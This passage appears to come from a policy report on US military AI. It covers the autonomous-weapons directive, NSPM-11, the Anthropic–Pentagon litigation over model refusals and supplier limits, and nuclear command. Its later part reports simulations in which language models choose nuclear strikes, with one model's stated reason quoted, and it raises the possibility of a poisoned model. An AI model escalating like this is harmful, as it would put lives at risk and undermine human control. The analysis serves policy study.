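| A supervised gun that shoots down rockets aimed at a staffed base | No | Local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks |
| The same gun, set to fire at attacking soldiers | Yes | The exemption covers only equipment as a target |
| A supervised gun that protects an uncrewed ship on operations from incoming drones | No | Defence of a deployed remote or autonomous vehicle |
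| An autonomous jammer that disables drones without physical force | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| Software that recommends targets to a commander | Outside the directive | Not a weapon system |
| An autonomous cyber weapon | Outside the directive | Excluded by name |

Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, said the rules excluded cyber weapons because other policies already governed them and the department saw no need to add them (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

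Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's rules on human judgment, testing, termination and legal review. The exemption for local defence is still a little odd, because a missile seconds away justifies letting a machine fire quickly, but not skipping a review that takes place years earlier. The drafters probably thought of such defences as familiar and fairly safe, since they shoot at equipment while someone watches. A new system built like Patriot would probably qualify when used to defend a base. But the exemption depends on what the weapon is meant to hit, and the Patriots that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 were meant to hit missiles.

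The service that wants a weapon normally makes the first judgment about whether the weapon needs a review, and it can ask the working group for advice. If the service claims an exemption, acquisition rules must require it to put the decision in writing, which at least allows someone to question it later.

In cases of "urgent military need", any one of the four reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review. The Deputy Secretary can then grant alone what normally takes six consents. The general rule on human judgment still applies under a waiver, but the directive neither defines urgent need nor sets an end date for waivers. Allowing waivers is sensible in a war, but without an end date, a weapon that the department rushed out in an emergency could stay in service without ever being reviewed.

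### No public record of reviews

It is unclear whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2019 that no weapon was known to have gone through it since 2012 (cited in Human Rights Watch, 2023). A defence official told a briefing in January 2023 that he could not comment on individual systems, and the department gave the same answer later that year (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). In June 2026, DefenseScoop still described the department as largely unforthcoming (*Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026).

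Few weapons may have needed a review, because designers keep a human in the process or the exemptions cover what they build. Or there may have been several reviews, all of them secret. The department has good reasons not to discuss particular weapons, but a yearly count of approvals, refusals and waivers would reveal little about them and would show whether the six consents are more than a formality.

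### The April targeting doctrine

Joint targeting doctrine sets out the official procedures American forces use to decide what to fire at. The Pentagon approved a new edition in April 2026 without announcing it, and Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* described its contents in June. The document is unclassified, but the only edition available to the public dates from 2018.

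A new chapter on the future describes today's systems as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions, and describes possible future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The officer's job would then change from approving actions to vetoing or aborting them. The chapter adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

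The chapter is a forecast, not permission, and a new autonomous weapon would still have to go through the directive's review unless it was exempt. The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. The change is less sharp than the wording suggests, since Patriot crews were already supervising an automatic mode in 1991.

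The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The Joint Staff said the revisions came from a multi-year process, so they were probably not a reaction to the war in Iran. The Pentagon's statement is about the present and the chapter is about the future, so they don't strictly contradict each other. However, the promise of a human in the loop covers only "critical" decisions, and someone has to decide which decisions those are.

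The directive excludes targeting software, and that gap becomes bigger if AI is to initiate actions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Just Security would keep the present definitions and make them more precise. The CSIS proposal addresses the gap more directly, but it could also bring much ordinary office software under weapons rules.

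### The President's 90-day order

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 3(a) gave the Defense Secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before.

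The order gives little detail about what the update should contain. The new text must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and fit the memorandum's general policy. That policy favours removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It also calls for AI that suppliers cannot disable, an issue in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

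The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A human on the loop would satisfy this definition. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment", but it also does not require the department to remove the phrase from the directive. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) emphasises clear lines of accountability under the constitutional chain of command. But a commander can be held accountable afterwards for an attack that no human approved.

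By late November, nearly three months after the deadline, there was no public sign of the update. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the update without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The January 2023 version is still the latest publicly available, so outsiders cannot tell what has changed, if anything.

### The counter-drone memorandum

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's September memorandum on counter-drone weapons treats delay in approval as an operational risk. The memorandum aims to reform the department's historically lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding these weapons, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memorandum on 10 November.

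The memorandum leaves the rules for operational use unchanged. A base might get its counter-drone gun sooner, but its crew would need the same permission to fire it. The argument for speed is strong, because drones can kill soldiers while a suitable defence awaits approval. But many counter-drone weapons would already be exempt from the directive's senior review, either as supervised defences against equipment or as jammers, so the six consents can't be the cause of their delay.

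### The bills in Congress

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put a set of rules on autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the text largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It would write the directive's review process into law, so a Defense Secretary could no longer abolish it by signing a new directive. It would also go further than the directive in several ways:

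| Subject | Directive of 2023 | Senate committee's text |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design must allow it | The department must ensure that personnel exercise it |
| Supervision | A feature of one class of weapon | Systems must allow for it |
| Termination | The weapon breaks off or asks the operator if it can't keep to its limits | Systems must include methods for intervention or termination |
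| Manual fallback | No general requirement | Fail-safe mechanisms must enable manual control |
| Records | Technologies and data sources must be auditable | Systems must keep records of the data and logic behind target selection |
| Incidents | Programmes monitor weapons after fielding | A repository collects failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |

The Patriot cases suggest that the last two provisions would be useful. Better records might have settled what the radars detected before Lieutenant White's death. Crews in Kuwait might have learned of the warning from the battery in Jordan through a repository of near misses, if they or their trainers had read it.

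Manual fallback is harder to achieve because the people who take over must still know how to do the job. Another section of the bill would have the Pentagon study how AI affects "essential warfighter skills". If supervision means a live link, weapons meant to fight without reliable communications could not comply. NOTUS points out that "appropriate levels of human judgment" remains vague in the bill too.

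The committee is open to these weapons. Liang quotes the draft as urging the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the draft also calls for a command to train forces and develop doctrine for robotic and autonomous systems. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says this command would parallel the department's own Project Agincourt. The draft would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

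The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon, but it would close the gap for software like Maven. It would have the department revise Directive 3000.09 to cover AI that supports or recommends decisions about force, including target development and the choice of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, calls this a "big change". He argues that a conventional planning staff has built-in checks because it combines many people with different expertise, while nobody can easily see how an AI reached its plan. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight but expects Congress to struggle to loosen the restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves.

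None of this is law yet. The Senate committee approved its bill 18 to 9, but a vote on 14 July to bring it to the floor went 50 to 46 in favour, short of the 60 votes needed. The House passed its bill 216 to 212 on 22 July. Staff of the two committees then began negotiating a compromise, and Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported after the Thanksgiving break that the committees' leaders were still finalising it. Both bills expire if Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027. Democrats won both houses in November, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so the provisions have a fair chance of returning next year if they fail this year.

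### Speed, scale and friendly fire

In NSPM-11, the administration begins its case for speed by arguing that earlier governments slowed the adoption of AI with undue bureaucracy, while competitors deployed autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. American weapons that wait for approval may lose to enemy weapons that don't. This is a serious argument about combat, but it depends on how well the enemy's weapons work, because an enemy gains little by firing quickly at the wrong targets.

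The number of weapons planned is another part of the case. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* reports that Hegseth wants about $50 billion to move from buying thousands of autonomous systems to fielding hundreds of thousands and eventually millions. If a large share of them flew at once, the military would not have enough trained people to approve each attack. Hegseth has also told officials to find rules that hinder the adoption of technology and that the department can change without Congress. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on AI may be outdated within six months. If he is right, a review designed for weapons that take a decade to develop will not suit drones that change every season.

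Critics doubt that the department will keep its safeguards under this pressure. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) cites the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits on military AI as a sign that it won't. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls on Congress to put robust guardrails into the defence bill. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking humans out of the decision makes killing easier, and therefore going to war easier. He may be right, but there is little evidence either way.

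Gallego made a more practical argument in a letter to Hegseth a week after the President's order. In it, Gallego (2026) warns that a rushed update could lead to accidents that kill American or allied troops, or civilians in countries that host American forces. A host government might respond by closing its bases or airspace to the United States. An adversary would then have a motive to cause such an accident deliberately, by feeding false data to a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded before testing it properly. His six questions were roughly these:

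1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire caused by the recommendations of decision-support systems?
2. Has the department studied whether adversaries want to use such incidents to deny the United States access to allied territory?
3. How is it balancing rapid adoption against manipulation of this kind?
4. What protects civilians in host countries?
5. Have allies been told about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory, and how regularly?
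6. Which civilian-harm staff work on these systems, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group have any of its own?

He asked for answers by 26 June and had received none when he spoke to NOTUS the week after he wrote. His questions are good ones even for someone who cares only about military effectiveness, because the reaction to the second Patriot shootdown more or less took the Patriot batteries out of the war. A few more months of testing would have been a smaller military setback.

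The department's arguments about speed in battle also don't justify a shorter review, because the six consents come before the weapon reaches a battlefield. They can delay its arrival, though, and in a war that delay may also lead to deaths. So the disagreement is about how much testing a new weapon needs before it is better to have it than to wait.

Horowitz told NOTUS that he is not very worried about the update because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, though he would still like Congress to write the human role into law. Some commanders seem cautious. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, says in the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) that he can imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but that people must have confidence it will deliver violence "only where we intend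 it to be delivered". That confidence has to come largely from realistic tests, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut two-thirds of the funding for the office that oversees operational testing.

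## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over who may restrict military AI

Directive 3000.09 lets Pentagon officials decide how much autonomy a weapon may have. In early 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, over whether a company may also set limits. Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model. This kind of software is trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions, analyse documents and, when connected to other programs, carry out tasks by itself.

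*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public record of the dispute. It quotes both sides' emails, statements and sworn declarations. The court ruled mostly for Anthropic, and an appeals court in Washington later ruled for the government in a parallel case, but the events are largely undisputed.

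### "Any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon had a special version, Claude Gov, from March 2025, and in July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms allowed work such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while both prohibitions were in force.

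In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand general policy, ordering officials in a memorandum on AI strategy to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services.

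Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limit on lethal autonomous warfare by saying that Claude was not yet reliable enough for it, given what a mistake could do. For the limit on surveillance, the company argued that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, that the limits came from how the models behave and that he was "not second-guessing" the department's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. But reliability was not Anthropic's only reason, since it also said that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

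Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was therefore threatening both to label the company a danger to national security and to treat it as essential. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that the department, not private companies, "makes military decisions", but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

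### The measures against the company

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology at once, though the Pentagon and some others would have six months to phase it out. Hegseth then accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He ordered the designation and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

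The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two laws. In the California case, the government's whole written rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth's order, that called Anthropic a "hostile party". Two days after writing it, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and the department told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

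### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, one for each law. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She held that this means covert acts, not openly insisting on a contract term. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the department used one by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

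The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Anthropic lost its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling also leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, provided it does so lawfully.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one.

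National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the laws differ. The law at issue in Washington covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was a form of manipulation. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a copy of an ABC News report, quotes her as saying that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

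The wording of the two laws explains much of the split, but not all of it. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the Washington majority rejected that claim. They may have differed partly because Lin was also judging the social media orders and the ban on unrelated business, which are harder to explain as precautions.

The Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the Washington ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. The law allows a wider exclusion after a review by several agencies, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that reaches every contractor (CNA, *Anthropic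 seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

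### Contract limits, built-in refusals and shut-offs

Much of the argument about a "veto" treats three different powers as one.

| Power | How it works | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| Contract limit | The customer promises not to use the product for certain purposes | Claimed, for two uses |
| Built-in refusal | Training makes the model decline certain requests | Acknowledged that it trains restrictions into Claude |
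| Shut-off | The supplier disables or alters a system that is already in use | Denied having this power |

Anthropic could not enforce its contract limits by technical means, and it could not see what the military asked Claude to do. If an officer had used Claude Gov to run an autonomous weapon, the company might never have found out. If it had found out, it could presumably have gone to court or declined to supply the next model, but neither would have stopped the weapon immediately.

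A built-in refusal takes effect immediately, without anyone at the company making a decision. The Washington majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude". The California court discusses only one example, from 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores requests for risk, but the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The order gives no instance of Claude Gov refusing a military task.

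The government's most alarming claim was Michael's warning, in his memo, that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic produced detailed evidence that it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. A deployed model does not change by itself. Anthropic can only offer a new one. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test it, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. Michael repeated the warning in a declaration on 17 March but left it out of another a week later. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model. AI models are opaque enough that tests could miss this, but that is true of any supplier's model, and the government showed no evidence that Anthropic had tried or planned to do it.

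The memo also said that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. Michael later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, the company's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Lin treated this as an offer to relax the limits and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. On Michael's account, the arrangement would have relaxed the limit but also given Anthropic an approval role, because the company would decide whether to allow each use that the limit prohibited. That might work for a surveillance programme planned over months, but there would be no time to call a supplier while defending a base against missiles. The government therefore had some reason to worry about this arrangement, even though its claim about a shut-off was unfounded.

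Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. He did not identify anything the company had done to stop it, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object.

### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

Both cases were pending when President Trump signed NSPM-11 in June. Section 2(c) directs agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The wording leaves unclear whether a company could also disable a system with approval. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) implies that it could, since it describes a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying a system without prior approval. Fudan University cites a Council on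 Foreign Relations analysis that links the clause directly to the dispute with Anthropic.

Section 2(c) clearly covers a shut-off. The rule concerns what a company is able to do, so a remote switch would break it even if the company promised never to use the switch. But according to undisputed evidence, Anthropic had no such switch, so Claude Gov already seems to have met this part of the rule.

It is less clear whether the clause covers built-in refusals. A model that declines a task arguably prevents its own use for that task, but most commercial models decline some tasks, and the memorandum does not specify how much refusal is allowed. Contract limits do not physically prevent any use, and the "any lawful use" policy addresses them more directly.

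The penalty is in Section 3(b), which directs the Defense Secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. They can do so for default, when a company has failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The rule also covers subcontractors, which matters because the Pentagon obtained Claude through other companies' platforms. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year, for example for an operational need or for testing, and must report each one to two of the President's assistants within 30 days.

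The White House memorandum does not define a "pattern", so it is unclear whether refusing the same contract term several times would count. Ending a contract under section 3(b) would be easier to defend in court than the February measures, because Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. A company could still sue if it believed an agency had ended its contract to punish it for its opinions.

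### The case against a supplier's veto

The President and the officials he appoints answer to voters, Congress and the courts for how the armed forces fight, while a company's executives answer to its owners. If a supplier's terms forbid something that the law permits and a commander has ordered, private managers have overruled the political leadership. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said control of military operations belongs to the President and the department, "not a tech company". Schlesinger and Milley faced a similar objection over nuclear orders, even though they held public office.

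This argument holds even if Anthropic is right about AI. A supplier with different politics could forbid the use of its software to defend a particular ally. A modern weapon also contains parts and code from many companies. If each company kept its own list of forbidden missions, commanders would have to check every list before acting and could carry out only the missions that no company had forbidden.

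According to America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a supplier that can withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. The Justice Department argued that Anthropic's limits could leave the Pentagon unsure how it could use Claude. "Lethal autonomous warfare" has no settled meaning, and someone would have to decide whether it covers a supervised gun set to fire at attacking soldiers. If Anthropic decided, it would be making a military judgment without knowing the threat.

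These are strong arguments against letting a supplier interrupt an operation, and they give the Pentagon good reason to buy from someone else. They don't justify barring a defence contractor from using Claude for its civilian customers, and the government did not defend that part of Hegseth's order in court.

### The case for a maker's limits

When a company declines to supply one use, the government can still find another supplier or build its own system. Hegseth said the department had many suppliers to choose from, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. A limit stated in the contract also gives commanders time to plan around it, unlike interference by a supplier during a battle.

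The maker may also know best when its product is likely to fail. Amodei cited Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" in his emails, and armies rely on similar advice from the makers of engines and explosives. But Anthropic insisted on a prohibition, whereas advice would have left the choice to the Pentagon, which does its own tests. Anthropic's defenders can reply that the people most likely to suffer from a mistake, including civilians and the military's own troops, have no say in whether to take the risk.

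Law and internal policy also leave gaps. "Any lawful use" is a weak limit when the law did not anticipate the technology. NSPM-11 forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but Anthropic was concerned about surveillance that is still lawful. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties. The Pentagon's weapons directive does not require a person to approve each attack, and a Defense Secretary can rewrite it without Congress. Hegseth had already cut most of the staff who worked on civilian harm. A supplier's limit is one of the few checks that the department cannot remove by itself.

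A supplier's limit is not a very strong check, though. Competitors can take the work, and in an internal memo reported by the press, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". A company can also abandon its own limits, as Anthropic did with most of its restrictions during the negotiations. An act of Congress would last longer and answer the objection that nobody elected the people who wrote the rule. The case for a supplier's limit is strongest while Congress has not acted.

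### Stopping a system from outside the chain of command

Anthropic had no usable power to stop an operation, because it could not see the military's requests or act on a deployed model. The Pentagon could give a supplier that power only by keeping a link from the company into classified systems, and an enemy could attack that link. The company's staff would also have to know enough about each operation to judge it. Section 2(c) sensibly rules out such a power, and Anthropic did not ask for it.

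But a supplier may be the first to discover a fault. Knowing about a fault does not help unless someone acts on it, as with Patriot's timing error before the Dhahran attack. If Anthropic discovered that a model in military use often mistook clinics for barracks, it could not switch the model off and could only warn the Pentagon. The published text of NSPM-11 does not specify who must act on such a warning or how quickly. Giving an officer the authority to suspend the system when a supplier reports a serious fault would fill that gap and leave the decision to stop with the military.

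## AI in nuclear command: crisis simulations and pledges of human control

Governments and their critics come closer to agreeing on nuclear launch than on any other military use of AI, because almost all say that a human must decide. In the United States, this requirement adds little to existing rules, since only the President may order nuclear use and people must carry out the order. But the President would decide within minutes, after a short briefing about events that nobody in the room can observe directly. AI could shape nearly everything in that briefing even if a human still makes the launch decision.

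### Four places for AI short of launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) includes the satellites and radars that watch for missiles, the people and computers that interpret the data, the planners, and the links to the forces. AI can be used at each stage.

| Stage | What AI could do | A mistake that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Separate missiles from other objects; flag faulty sensors | Reports a missile that isn't there, or discards a real one |
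| Assessment | Merge satellite, radar and intelligence data into one judgment | Presents a doubtful reading as near-certain |
| Options | Draft and rank possible responses | Leaves out waiting, or ranks it last |
| Communications | Detect intruders; route messages around damaged links | Blocks a genuine order or passes a false one |

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is probably a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or detect a malfunctioning sensor. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans software that would combine data from many sources and find connections that analysts might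 miss.

It is unclear how widely AI is used in nuclear command. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command said AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission of interpreting huge streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks this year that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though AI was already helping to protect NC3 networks from hackers. Both accounts could be right if Strategic Command uses AI mostly for ordinary data analysis.

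Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that the slogan "no AI in NC3" is "profoundly wrong", because AI would greatly help early warning. He would keep AI out of the decision to use the weapons. He has a good case, because warning systems have made serious mistakes, including a false warning of 2,200 Soviet missiles that Brzezinski nearly reported to President Carter. Software that catches a bad sensor could spare a President from having to decide whether to launch.

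But McGuire's line does not protect a President from a bad briefing. A President who sees only the words "attack, high confidence" keeps full formal authority to refuse to act, but has only a general distrust of machines to weigh against those words. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, warns in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that commanders may also receive "algorithm-generated menus of response options" that leave out more creative solutions. Automation bias would make both problems worse.

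Even without AI, presidents have long chosen from a short menu that planners wrote beforehand, and have relied on officers to interpret the radar. AI could reduce the number of independent checks behind the briefing. At present, ground radar can confirm what the satellites have detected. If one program merges both sets of data before anyone looks at them, a single error in that program could produce both the warning and its apparent confirmation. The two Patriot batteries that reported the same false missile in 2003 may have had a similar problem. An officer who can still call up the radar data separately can check the warning against it.

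### Petrov's false alarm

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, is the best-known person to overrule a warning computer. On the night of 26 September 1983 he was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when the satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. By his account, the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. The usual explanation is that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the flare of rocket engines.

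Petrov gave several reasons in later interviews. He thought the Americans would start a war with hundreds of missiles, not five. He knew the satellite system was new and did not trust it. Ground radar showed nothing, although it could not have detected the missiles until some minutes later. A system that gave him a single merged verdict might have hidden the radar reading and made his experience with the satellite system useless.

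The odds also favoured him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system produces 10 false alarms a year and that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 a year. The chance that any one alarm is real is roughly:

0.001 ÷ (10 + 0.001) ≈ 0.01%

Now suppose that better software removes 99% of the false alarms and never misses an attack:

0.001 ÷ (0.1 + 0.001) ≈ 1%

The software has removed nearly all the false alarms, but 99 of every 100 remaining alarms are still false. Because the operator now sees a false alarm once in ten years instead of ten times a year, they may well mistake it for a real attack. A real attack is more likely during a crisis, so an alarm is more credible then, but a false alarm could also do the most damage at that time.

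Petrov's story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Much of the detail comes from Petrov himself, years afterwards. His job was to report warnings, not to launch missiles, and his superiors might have doubted the warning even if he had reported it as genuine, so it is unclear how close the alarm came to starting a war. It is also a single case, remembered because it ended well. An officer who dismissed every warning would almost always be right, but would also dismiss the warning of a real attack.

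The case also does not show that people are better at this than software. A modern program might have recognised the sunlight, which would have been better than relying on who happened to be on duty.

### Eight nations run by language models

Several researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how the models handle a crisis. Such models could plausibly draft options or summarise intelligence for a commander, but a different kind of software classifies missile tracks.

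*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early study, tested five models that are now several generations old. In each simulation, the same model ran all eight nations for 14 turns, each representing one day. On every turn, it picked each nation's actions from 27 kinds, from trade talks and disarmament to invasion and nuclear attack. The researchers did not tell the models that this was a simulation. They ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios, for 150 simulations in all. One scenario began with no conflict, one with an invasion and one with a cyberattack.

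The table gives nuclear actions as a share of all actions.

| Model | No starting conflict | Invasion | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.21% | 0.13% | 0.17% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.20% | 0.18% | 0.14% |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.08% | 7.09% | 6.71% |

The percentages for GPT-3.5 look small because each of its runs contained hundreds of actions. It averaged about one nuclear action per run, and GPT-4-Base averaged about 20. GPT-4-Base is GPT-4 without the later training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Its stated reason for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." Nobody would sell the model as an adviser in that state, but Rivera and colleagues point out that people can remove a model's safety training fairly easily.

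The team also scored each turn for escalation, giving peaceful actions negative values and violent actions positive values that rose with their severity. The average score was higher at the end than at the start for every model in every scenario, though most increases were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 had the largest increase, from about 10 to 26 in the scenario that began without a conflict.

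Average scores can mislead a commander who is choosing an AI adviser. In that scenario, Llama-2-Chat had the lowest average of the five models but still used nuclear weapons in some runs, while GPT-4 never used them even though its average was more than twice as high.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a game built around nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population.

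The tournament had 21 games across seven scenarios, with 329 turns in total. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit, and 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Moves at the nuclear level carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident, in which the game replaced the chosen action with an action up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew the action was accidental.

| | Reached tactical nuclear level | Reached level of strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
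|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Either side, share of games | 95% | 76% | Three instances |

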